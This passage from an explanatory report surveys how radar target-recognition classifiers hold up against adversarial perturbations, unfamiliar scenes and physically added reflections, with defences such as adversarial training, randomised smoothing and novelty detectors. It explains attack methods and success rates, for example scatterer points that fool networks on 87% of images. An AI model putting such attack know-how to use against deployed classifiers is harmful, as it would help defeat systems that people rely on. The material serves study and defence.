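Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then found that further training on these one-step perturbations could make networks less robust by DeepFool's measure. It also raised one network's error rate on unaltered photographs from 11.5% to 21.2%. Training the same network on DeepFool's smaller perturbations made it about 40% more robust and left its error rate at 11.2%. The researchers suspect that the one-step perturbations were too large. When they enlarged DeepFool's perturbations, an image of a "1" could end up really looking like a "7", and training a network to call it a "1" would teach it an error.

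Mądry and colleagues also found that, with a large *ε*, networks trained against the one-step method overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to a stronger attack. They trained instead against projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps from a random starting point and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was right 87.3% of the time on unaltered images, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by about eight points.

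Size mattered too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the strong attack, some gave every image the same label.

### Cones, cylinders and hourglasses

In their longer report on the Lincoln study, Goodwin and colleagues give missile defence as one reason for the work. An opponent may know little about how the defender's classifier works, but controls what the defender's radars observe during the opponent's own missile tests. The defender may train the classifier on recordings of those tests, which gives the opponent a chance to corrupt the training data. The experiment instead examined altered inputs to a classifier already trained on uncorrupted data, and assumed an attacker who knows the network's gradients.

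The researchers generated 715 objects shaped like cylinders, cones, cylinders with a domed end, or hourglasses. Each was between one and four metres long, and half had a ring, such as a groove, at a random position. A program calculated the echoes that an aircraft circling each object would receive. Varying the object's orientation, the aircraft's path and the background noise gave 1,000 SAR images per object, or 715,000 in total.

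The shapes resemble warheads and rocket stages, but the simulation did not include tumbling, decoys that imitate another object, or a radar looking into space. With a bandwidth of 0.5 GHz, the radar could separate echoes about 30 cm apart, so an object seen lengthwise spanned about three to thirteen of these intervals.

An opponent can't edit the pixels of a radar's image, so Goodwin and colleagues altered the received signal. Let *s* be the signal and *g* the processing that turns it into an image, so that *x* = *g*(*s*). The altered image is

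*x*′ = *g*(*s* + *η*),

where *η* comes from the fast gradient sign method with *ε* = 0.001. (Their formula takes the gradient with respect to the image, which has a different size from the signal, so they presumably carried the gradient back through the image processing.) Every pixel depends on many parts of the signal, and a small change in the signal can therefore affect the whole image.

They compared an ordinary convolutional network with five variants. "Adversarial" training added the altered images to the loss. "Pose" training made the network estimate the object's orientation as well as its shape. "Similarity" training trained the network to produce similar internal features for objects with the same shape and similar sizes and orientations. The researchers trained each variant four times, holding back a different quarter of the data for testing each time, and measured robustness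 with DeepFool.

| Training | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% ± 1.1% | 0.0201 ± 0.0011 |
| Pose | 89.9% ± 0.9% | 0.0209 ± 0.0006 |
| Similarity | 92.1% ± 1.3% | 0.0204 ± 0.0008 |
| Pose and similarity | 91.2% ± 1.3% | 0.0204 ± 0.0018 |
| Adversarial | 87.1% ± 0.6% | 0.0213 ± 0.0011 |
| Adversarial and similarity | 88.9% ± 0.5% | 0.0224 ± 0.0026 |

Combining adversarial and similarity training gave the highest robustness, 0.0224 ± 0.0026 compared with 0.0201 ± 0.0011 for ordinary training, but the error ranges overlap. Goodwin and colleagues do not specify what the ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations over the four runs, the gain is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance.

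Goodwin and colleagues write that every variant was more robust than the ordinary network. This is true of the averages, but the error ranges for robustness of all five variants overlap with the ordinary network's. Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and similarity training alone raised it by the same amount, and neither error range for accuracy overlaps with the ordinary network's.

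The gain is also small in absolute terms. The images record echo strength in decibels, and one unit of the network's input equals 50 decibels. If a typical pixel has a value of 0.5 and the perturbation is spread evenly, a robustness of 0.0201 corresponds to a change of about 0.50 decibels per pixel, and 0.0224 to about 0.56. Both networks could be fooled by changes far smaller than those radar engineers expect between two views of the same vehicle.

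The results varied with viewing angle, which the averages don't show. Accuracy was highest from the front, where the shapes differ most, and lower from behind, where the base of a cone looks much like the end of a cylinder. Robustness was lowest near broadside. There the radar receives a strong, mirror-like reflection that contains little information about the shape, so a small change to the signal can alter the predicted label. Adversarial training helped at all angles, but an opponent who can choose how an object faces the radar would still look for the angle where the classifier is weakest.

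### Training on signals, testing on images

The researchers trained the network on perturbations of the signal, then used DeepFool to measure its robustness to perturbations of the image. DeepFool can change each pixel separately, but a real change in an echo affects several neighbouring pixels together, because the pixels were 3.75 cm apart and the radar could resolve only 30 cm, or about eight pixels. Some of the perturbations that DeepFool found may therefore be impossible to produce with any radar signal, and the measure may understate how well the network resists those that are possible.

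Converting the image to decibels also makes the same change in amplitude appear larger in dark pixels than in bright ones. If a change in the signal adds 0.01 to the amplitude of two pixels, one with an amplitude of 1 becomes 0.09 decibels brighter, while one with an amplitude of 0.01 becomes 6 decibels brighter. A weak extra echo can therefore produce a large change in the dark parts of the image. The same robustness score could correspond to quite different amounts of signal, depending on where in the image the network is vulnerable.

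The score divides the size of the perturbation by the size of the image's values, so it also depends on which echo strength the engineers arbitrarily chose to call zero. Comparing the six variants is still fair because they all used the same scale, but 0.0224 isn't comparable with a score for photographs.

A more direct test would attack the signal itself with perturbations of several measured sizes. Goodwin and colleagues partly did this by plotting accuracy on cones as the perturbation grew. The network with adversarial and similarity training lost less accuracy than the ordinary one. Goodwin and colleagues acknowledged that a perturbation spread over the whole signal may not correspond to any physical feature that an opponent could add to a target. They hoped instead to generate changes that resembled bolts, grooves or antennas, and others later pursued this approach in research on physically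 constrained attacks.

Majumder (2024), in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, describes experiments from 2020 in which Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues added perturbations directly to MSTAR images. For CVDome, a second collection, they instead altered the radar's phase history, the raw record of the echoes, before forming the images. Their two remedies were adversarial training and a more robust network design. Majumder concludes that relevant training data can improve adversarial robustness, and that it should cover enough angles, noise and clutter to capture a target's important features.

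### A guarantee within a radius

DeepFool gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. A defender would rather have a lower limit, a distance within which no error is possible. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a limit in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, for a method that works with any classifier.

Software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, *p*₁ the probability of the most common label and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that the most common label stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

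*R* = (*σ*/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)],

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and the classifier returns "tank" for 90% of the noisy copies and "truck" for the other 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.64. The attacker can shift all the noisy copies together, but after a small shift their distribution still mostly overlaps the original one. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the classifier that would lose the most "tank" labels from a given shift has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even that classifier returns "tank" for more than half of the copies until the shift reaches 0.64.

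The limit is also the best possible without more information about the classifier. For any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its most common label.

Software has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.993. With *σ* at 0.5, that gives a radius of about 1.23. A larger radius requires either more copies, which take time that a radar may not have, or more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate.

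Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs whose label is correct and guaranteed not to change within the radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
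| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 3% of the brightness range each. Physical countermeasures can easily exceed that. If a vehicle covers 800 pixels of a radar image and a net dims each by a fifth of the brightness range, the Euclidean norm of the change is 0.2 × √800 = 5.7, far larger than any radius in the table. Even turning the vehicle by a few degrees, which moves its bright points, could be too large a change. Yet the guarantee covers a vast number of faint pixel patterns that no object could produce.

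Engineers could bring the guarantee closer to the physics by adding the noise to the received signal. The theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier, so they could treat the image processing as part of it. The guarantee would then cover any extra echo whose strength is within the radius, whatever produced it. But a change as strong as the target's own echo could cancel that echo and leave only the signal from the ground, which a classifier should not label as a tank. A useful guarantee can therefore cover only countermeasures that are weak compared with the target's echo. It would not normally cover a disguise that replaces a warhead's signature with a different one.

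The theorem guarantees that the label is stable but not that it is correct. If a classifier mistakes a good decoy for a warhead in nearly all the noisy copies, the wrong label gets a large radius.

### Attackers who adapt

Defences without such a guarantee have a poor record. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that other researchers soon found that most had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. The inventors had typically tested their defence against existing attacks, but a real opponent would study the defence and design a new attack.

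Gradient masking can make such an evaluation go wrong. A defence may leave the network as vulnerable as before but make its gradients useless near the original image, so an attack that follows them fails. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes this effect in networks trained on one-step perturbations. These networks resisted attacks that used their own gradients better than attacks calculated on another network, the opposite of what one would expect if they were robust. An attacker can avoid the problem by taking a random step before following the gradient, or by training a substitute network and using its gradients.

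Substitute networks also matter for military systems, whose own networks are secret. They work because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with a seven-step method, first using its own gradients and then those of a separately trained copy. The network classified 50.0% of images correctly under the first attack and 64.2% under the second, so secrecy helped but still left many errors. The copy had the same design and training data as the original, so an opponent who had to guess both would probably do worse.

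Some defences make random changes to each input so that an attacker can't predict the result. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) warns that this can help an attacker who can try repeatedly. If an altered input fools the classifier 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. The paper recommends avoiding randomness whenever possible. Randomised smoothing is less exposed to this problem because it outputs the most common label across many noisy copies of the input, and that label rarely changes between attempts.

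In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues reviewed defences with a focus on cyber security, but did not test any. They consider adversarial training promising if the training attacks represent those the system will meet, and suggest repeating it periodically as new attacks appear. That is harder for a missile defence, because its operators may not see an opponent's best countermeasure before a war.

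The Lincoln experiment provides only limited evidence about adaptive attackers. DeepFool uses the trained network's gradients, so it responds to the defence to some extent, but it is a single attack. If adversarial training had partly masked the gradients, DeepFool would have taken a longer route to the boundary and the measured robustness would have been higher, even if a shorter route existed. Goodwin and colleagues planned to develop attacks that could defeat adversarially trained networks, and such attacks would have tested the 11% gain more strictly.

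In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on the wider problem. It aimed to develop a theory of what makes a classifier defensible, create defences against broad classes of attack, and build a testbed for evaluating them. By the end of 2021, its researchers had released the Armory testbed, training materials, and a collection of photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object detectors. They had also contributed to an open-source toolbox of attacks and defences. These products help developers test their defences more thoroughly, but they do not guarantee robustness.

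In 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that robustness to small perturbations was still largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences lacked rigour. They argue that language models pose even harder problems, because researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack and can't limit what an attacker may write, and because people still find better attacks than software does. In the earlier work on image classifiers, the attacker had a clear goal and an explicit limit on the perturbation, and software could search for the worst case by following gradients. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

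Radar classification shares some of the older problem's advantages, since a label is either right or wrong and anyone testing their own network can use its gradients. But no simple limit describes everything an opponent could do to an object or its surroundings, so developers have no agreed set of perturbations to search for the worst case. Rando and colleagues also note that outsiders struggle to reproduce results on commercial models whose owners keep the details private. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a classified military system at all.

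## Unfamiliar targets and conditions, from 2019

A classifier can also fail badly on untampered input if the object or viewing conditions differ from the training data. Since 2019, researchers have published radar collections designed to measure the resulting drop in accuracy. Simulated images, more varied real images and pretraining on radar data have all helped somewhat, but in the largest public vehicle collection a change of scene still cuts accuracy from 96% to between 13% and 34%. Researchers have also tried to make classifiers flag inputs they were not trained for, but this works only as well as developers can predict those inputs.

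### Right 25% of the time, confident 90% of the time

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking at an angle for one surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

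What Defense One calls a subtle tweak changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so outsiders can't tell which of them lowered the accuracy. The Defense One report does not name the program or the type of sensor, or give the number of test images or the accuracy before the change. It is also unclear whether 90% was the average confidence score or the share of labels above some threshold.

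Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's account of an experiment. The same article reports that Maven, a Pentagon system already in use, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024, are hard to interpret without details of the test.

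The usual remedy is to collect more varied training data, but an air force can't photograph an opponent's missiles from every angle, as a driverless car company can with pedestrians. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly rely on artificially generated data instead.

### SAMPLE and the synthetic-to-measured gap

In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a collection that pairs real MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, its developers wanted to remove every avoidable difference between the real and simulated images. They corrected the MSTAR programme's three-dimensional computer models, then used photographs taken during the radar flights to position each model's doors, hatches and equipment correctly, because even a small hatch matters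 at a wavelength of about 3 cm. They also copied the radar's settings and the way it formed its images.

The simulated scenes still differed from real ones. Their ground is flat, evenly rough and empty, while real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and different kinds of soil. Their vehicles have no dents or dirt. The software also approximates how radar waves scatter, because an exact calculation would take too long. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the simple ground noticeably changes the brightness of the clutter and the strength of the speckle, the graininess that appears when echoes from many small reflectors interfere.

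The developers found that a network trained on measured images was nearly perfect on other measured images from a similar angle, while a network trained only on simulated images did far worse on measured ones. They also plotted the internal features that a network trained on measured images produced for measured and simulated images. The features for the simulated and measured images of each vehicle were mostly side by side without quite overlapping, so the network was responding both to the vehicle and to whatever distinguishes a simulation from a measurement.

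Other researchers have tried several ways to close the gap. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* cites an accuracy of 65% for a standard network trained directly on simulated images, and almost 71% on MSTAR for networks trained only on images from the MOCEM simulator. Another team reached almost 95% after using a second network to make the simulated images look more realistic. That network has to learn from real radar images what the simulator leaves out, so this approach still requires measurements.

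The developers of SAMPLE consider training on simulated images alone the hardest problem they set. Inkawhich and colleagues addressed it with an approach that relies on data augmentation, and Rainey and colleagues later adopted that approach. Software alters the training images at random, for example by adding noise, so that the network cannot depend on details that the simulator gets wrong.

A good score on SAMPLE is still an optimistic estimate of performance in the field. The collection has 806 pairs for training, at depression angles of 14° to 16°, and 539 for testing, at 17°. It covers only a 70° range of viewing directions and contains no variants of any vehicle. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that SAMPLE's developers had detailed records of the exact vehicles the radar measured, whereas an opponent's vehicles may differ considerably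 from the available computer models.

*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that SAMPLE's developers shifted the measured images until each vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart. This required knowing which vehicle was in each image, which is what a classifier has to determine. Both papers offer other simulated data as an alternative to SAMPLE, but its developers describe the same careful matching as its main purpose. SAMPLE is useful for studying the gap under controlled conditions but poorly suited to estimating how large the gap will be for a vehicle that nobody could inspect.

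### New scenes, angles and sensors

Measured data became more varied in 2025, when researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology released the collection that Shaya later used for the experiments on civilian vehicles. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a radar on a drone to record 40 types of car, bus, truck and special vehicle in five scenes. They recorded at four depression angles, in the X-band and the shorter-wavelength Ku-band, and with four polarisations, which are combinations of the directions in which the transmitted and received waves vibrate. The project took nearly two years.

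Shaya found that the collection's headline figure of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, which leaves 97,375. Each view appears in four polarisations, so there are about 24,300 separate views. That is 1.7 times the number of images in MSTAR, so the collection's main advantage over MSTAR is its variety.

Liu and colleagues tested ten networks. SARATR-X had learned from radar images before this training, and ConvNeXt from photographs.

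| Training data → test data | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of all images | 96.4% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| X-band → Ku-band | 89.2% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| One polarisation → the other three | 84.6% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| 15° depression → 30° | 58.1% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 15° depression → 60° | 20.5% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| 60° range of directions → all others | 26.4% | 21.1% | 29.0% |
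| Simple scenes → cluttered scenes | 19.5% | 16.5% | 33.6% |

The top rows probably overstate the networks' performance. Each image has three counterparts in other polarisations, which show the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction. In a random split that puts 70% of the images in the training set, the chance that all three counterparts of a test image also fall in the test set is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of the test images therefore have at least one near-duplicate in the training set.

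The tests across polarisations and bands have a similar weakness. A network trained on one polarisation is tested on the same vehicles and backgrounds in the other three. The two bands have almost equal numbers of images from the same scenes, so Liu and colleagues presumably recorded the same views in both. Familiar backgrounds can help a network considerably: when Shaya removed the vehicles from the random split, 63.3% of the classifications were still correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that the better networks cope well with a change of band or polarisation. Their results support this for places in the training data, but a new radar would usually also record new places.

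High accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. The ViT network came last of the ten on the random split, with 76.4%, but first on new viewing directions. HDANet came fifth on the random split and first in new scenes, possibly because it is also trained to separate the vehicle from the background. In woodland, HDANet got 27.6% right, while SARATR-X got 2.7%, about the same as guessing among 40 labels.

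The shape of the vehicles also seems to affect which directions the networks classify most accurately. After training on directions from 0° to 60°, SARATR-X was right 46.7% of the time between 300° and 360° but only 28.9% of the time between 60° and 120°, although both ranges border the training data. Most vehicles are nearly symmetrical, so the view from 330° is roughly a mirror image of the view from 30°.

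Shaya studied depression angles more closely by training every network on 230 images per vehicle type and changing only the angles the images came from. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. A wider range of training angles did not help. A network trained only at 30° got 71.0% right at 45°. Taking half of the training images from 15° instead lowered accuracy to 63.9%, while taking half from 60° left it almost unchanged at 71.3%. Someone who can collect only a fixed number of images would therefore do better to collect them near the angle they expect than to spread them evenly. But this requires knowing the angle in advance, and an opponent's movements or air defences may force a different one.

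Adding training data brings diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about the same number of points each time they cut the training data by the same factor. Doubling a small collection is feasible, but doubling a large one like ATRNet-STAR for the same gain might take another two years of work.

### Pretraining on radar images

Pretraining is attractive because it uses images that nobody has labelled. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images, but the method has to deal with speckle. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, write the measured value of a pixel as

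*x* = *s* · *n*,

where *s* is the brightness without speckle and *n* is a random factor with an average of 1. Suppose a network has to predict the hidden pixel *x* and manages to predict *s* perfectly. Its average squared error is still *s*² Var(*n*). For a basic radar image without any averaging, Var(*n*) is 1, and the typical error is as large as the brightness itself. Training then adjusts the network in response to random fluctuations that would be different on the next flight.

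The new version instead predicts features such as the logarithm of the ratio of brightness between neighbouring regions. Averaging over a region evens out much of the speckle, and the ratio stays the same if the whole image becomes brighter. The software calculates such features at six scales, and training determines how much weight each scale gets. When the researchers varied the speckle artificially, this prediction target changed nearly a hundred times less than the pixels. They also report leading results on twelve collections of radar images.

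A feature that is stable under speckle may still vary between scenes. For example, the boundary between two patches of vegetation can produce a stable brightness ratio, which a network could use as a shortcut to recognise the place. Shaya found that the original SARATR-X relied on backgrounds more than ConvNeXt did, and the same background-only test would show whether the new training target has changed that.

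Some researchers use photographs to guide the training. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) starts with a large network trained on photographs, which turns pictures of each vehicle type into a typical set of features. A radar network then learns both to classify radar images and to produce features close to those of the right type. It needs no photographs after training. The photographs should help most where a vehicle's shape distinguishes it in both kinds of image, but they contain no information about how metal corners reflect radar waves.

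### Calibration after a shift

If engineers can't prevent errors in new conditions, they would at least like the classifier to report lower confidence. They measure calibration by sorting the labels into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of labels in group *b* and *n* the total number. Suppose 600 labels have an average confidence of 95% and 93% of them are right, while another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052. If all the labels in the Air Force test had a confidence of about 90%, the error there was 0.65.

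A network calculates its confidence from a raw score *z* for each class, usually with the softmax function:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The number *T*, called the temperature, is normally 1. Engineers can correct an overconfident network by raising it. With raw scores of 6 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for gun, the confidence in "tank" is 0.98 at a temperature of 1 and 0.82 at a temperature of 2. The label stays the same because "tank" still has the highest score. Engineers choose the value of *T* that makes confidence match accuracy on held-back examples.

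The correction depends on those examples, which normally come from familiar conditions. Suppose a network labels 1,000 images from the usual angle with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated for that angle. It also labels 1,000 images from a new angle with 90% confidence but gets only 250 right. Adding the new images to the calibration set doesn't solve the problem. Since 1,150 of the 2,000 labels are right, the engineers would lower the reported confidence to 57.5%, which is far too low for the usual angle and more than twice the 25% accuracy at the new one. Adjusting the confidence score can't separate two sets of images that receive the same score.

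A radar's operators know the depression angle, and Shaya's results show that accuracy depends strongly on how far that angle is from the nearest one in the training data. Software could lower its confidence or warn the operator when the difference is large. In the Air Force test, the switch from an oblique to a nearly vertical view would have triggered such a warning before the program labelled any missiles. The difference would be only a rough guide, because accuracy at a difference of 15° ranged from 37% to 73%, depending on the angles involved. This method would also miss changes that nobody records, such as a new layer of equipment on a vehicle.

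### Flagging unfamiliar objects

Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* that ordinary training assumes a closed world and does not teach a network how to treat a new type of target. Template-matching systems of the 1990s made the same assumption. Researchers therefore add a detector that scores each input for novelty and flags it if the score exceeds a limit.

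The simplest detector flags inputs whose highest softmax probability is low. It needs no extra training, but softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. An unfamiliar vehicle with raw scores of 1, −3 and −4 gets the same 0.98 for "tank" as the vehicle that scored 6, 2 and 1, even though the evidence for every class is weaker. Some detectors therefore use log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), which also reflects the overall level of the scores and is about 6.0 for the familiar vehicle and 1.0 for the unfamiliar one.

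A detector can also look at the network's internal features and measure how far an input lies from the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d*ₖ² = (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ),

where *h* is the list of features for the input, *μ*ₖ is the average list for class *k*, and the matrix *Σ* describes how the features normally vary. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. Suppose tanks have two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. An input that differs from the average tank by 1 in both has a squared distance of 1 + 25 = 26, nearly all of it from the feature that hardly varies among tanks.

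This detector can miss a new vehicle, because training favours features that separate the known vehicles from each other, and the new one may differ from them in features the network does not use. The opposite error is likely if the training images are simulated. In the SAMPLE developers' plot, measured images of a known vehicle lay slightly apart from simulated ones, so a strict limit could flag a real T-72 as unfamiliar.

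Ensembles look for disagreement. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The disagreement is

*H*(average of the *p*'s) − average of the *H*(*p*)'s, where *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

If one network gives "tank" 95% and another gives "truck" 95%, the average is close to even and its *H* is 0.69, while each network's own *H* is 0.20. The disagreement is the difference, 0.49. If both networks give each label 50%, the average is just as even but the disagreement is zero, which suggests a poor image of a familiar object. An ensemble needs more computing time, and it fails when its members share an error. Networks trained on the same images can all learn to rely on the same background, such as grass, and their agreement is then no better as evidence than that of the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

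Outlier exposure uses examples of unfamiliar objects during training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a term to the ordinary loss:

average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over known examples + *λ* × average of *L*ₒ(*f*(*x*′)) over outliers,

where *λ* sets the weight of the new term. For a classifier, *L*ₒ is usually −(1/*K*) Σ log *p*ₖ, which is smallest when the network spreads its confidence evenly over all *K* classes. With ten classes, an even spread gives 2.3. A network that gives an outlier 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gets 4.2, and training pushes it towards the even spread. Inkawhich and colleagues combined this method with adversarial training for radar images.

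*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) suggests scraping, curating or downloading the outliers. This is easy with photographs but difficult with radar images of military vehicles. The choice of outliers also matters. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained networks on a hundred classes of small photographs, using different collections as outliers, and tested them on a separate collection. The networks did better when the outliers closely resembled the known classes.

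Tests of detectors vary just as much in difficulty. Rainey and colleagues included 7,200 photographs of everyday objects, converted to small greyscale images, alongside radar images of vehicles. A detector that flags those photographs may still miss a new type of tank. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) tested a classifier for seven MSTAR vehicles on unfamiliar images at several levels of difficulty, including simulated vehicles on different backgrounds. Detection of held-out targets improved markedly with more training examples per known vehicle, but detection of the other unfamiliar images stayed about the same. A network seems to need enough training on its known vehicles before it can distinguish them from similar new ones.

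### Choosing the limit

Lowering a detector's limit catches more new objects but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a sensor sees 1,000 objects, of which 50 are of a new type. Novelty scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar objects and on 2 for new ones. The AUROC is then 0.92, meaning that a new object scores higher than a familiar one 92% of the time. In the last column, missing a new object counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

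| Limit | New objects missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 9% | 495 |
| 1 | 8 of 50 | 151 of 950 | 22% | 311 |
| 2 | 25 of 50 | 22 of 950 | 53% | 522 |

Of the three limits, 1 gives the lowest total penalty for errors, but almost four in five of its flags are false alarms. An analyst with an hour might check all 193 flagged objects, but a crew with only a minute couldn't. People may also stop taking the warnings seriously if they keep getting false alarms. If only 5 of the 1,000 objects were new, about 97% of the flags would be false alarms, although the AUROC would be the same.

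Engineers can estimate the number of false alarms from familiar objects, which they have. To estimate the number of misses, they need new objects, and they use those that somebody thought to collect or simulate. If the new type that actually appears looks more like the known vehicles, so that its scores centre on 0.5 instead of 2, a detector with the limit at 1 would miss 35 of the 50 instead of 8. The false-alarm rate would not change, so tests on familiar objects would not reveal the extra misses.

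*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that what a detector learns from one set of outliers carries over to others that were absent from training. But the researchers chose both the training and test outliers, whereas an opponent can choose a vehicle or disguise after the detector is finished. Even without an opponent, the choice of data leaves gaps. Liu and colleagues recorded most of ATRNet-STAR in dry weather with a light wind and kept the vehicles apart, so engineers who tune a detector on those images will have little idea how it behaves in heavy rain or over a crowded car park.

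## Attacks that physics permits, from 2022

An opponent can make a vehicle look unfamiliar by fixing reflectors to it, covering it or interfering with the radar's signal. Since 2022, researchers have designed adversarial examples that stay within at least some of the physical limits on such changes. In one simulation, three added reflections fooled classifiers on 87% of radar images when the attacker knew the network, but on 26% when the attacker had designed the reflections for a different network. By late 2025, nobody had published a demonstration against a real radar.

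### Why pixels are a poor model of an enemy

The gradient methods of 2013 to 2018 assume that an attacker can set every pixel of an image. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that a radar produces its images internally, so an attacker would have to break into the system to do this. From outside, an attacker can only influence the echoes from which the radar forms its image.

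An attacker using reflectors has little control over the fine detail of a radar image. Each reflector's echo spreads over several pixels in a pattern that depends on the radar's bandwidth and flight path, and the echo changes with the viewing angle. The attacker therefore can't brighten one pixel and dim its neighbour at will.

Pixel attacks are also too restrictive in one way. They limit the size of the change to hide it from people, but people find radar images hard to read. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) note in *SAIPAS* that this makes subtlety less necessary, because the defender probably relies on software. An enemy may be free to add a reflection as bright as the vehicle.

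Very small pixel changes are also fragile. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. DeepFool's perturbations fooled eight networks on an average of 96.1% of images before filtering and 4.4% after. A single simulated reflection fooled them on 53.7% before filtering and 40.1% after. The size of the changes matters as well as the physics, since the rate for one pixel-based method that makes larger changes fell only from 80.0% to 69.2%.

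Most published attacks are "white-box", meaning the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. This is a sensible assumption when a defender is testing its own classifier, but an enemy will rarely have seen the classifier.

### Adding reflections to measured images

Peng and colleagues' 2022 attack uses the scattering-centre model, which treats a vehicle's echo as the sum of echoes from a few strong points. (The same group later developed the clutter-replacement method for MSTAR.) Software calculates how an extra point would appear in the radar image and adds it to a measured one:

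*x*′ = *x* + *I*(*θ*),

where *θ* describes the point's position, strength and shape. A search then looks for values of *θ* that raise the classifier's loss. The attacker chooses seven numbers per point instead of thousands of pixels.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had classified correctly. One added point fooled the networks on 53.7% of images on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. In one example, a network labelled a rocket launcher as a tank with 97% confidence. When the researchers prepared three points for one network and tried them on the others, the average success rate dropped to 25.7%, even though all the networks were trained on the same MSTAR images.

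Part of the effect comes from how engineers prepare the images. They usually scale each image so that its brightest pixel equals one, so a reflector slightly brighter than the vehicle dims everything else. In a test on 100 images, allowing the added point to be half a decibel brighter than the target's strongest point raised the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 69.0%. A defender could presumably remove this part of the effect by using a fixed brightness scale.

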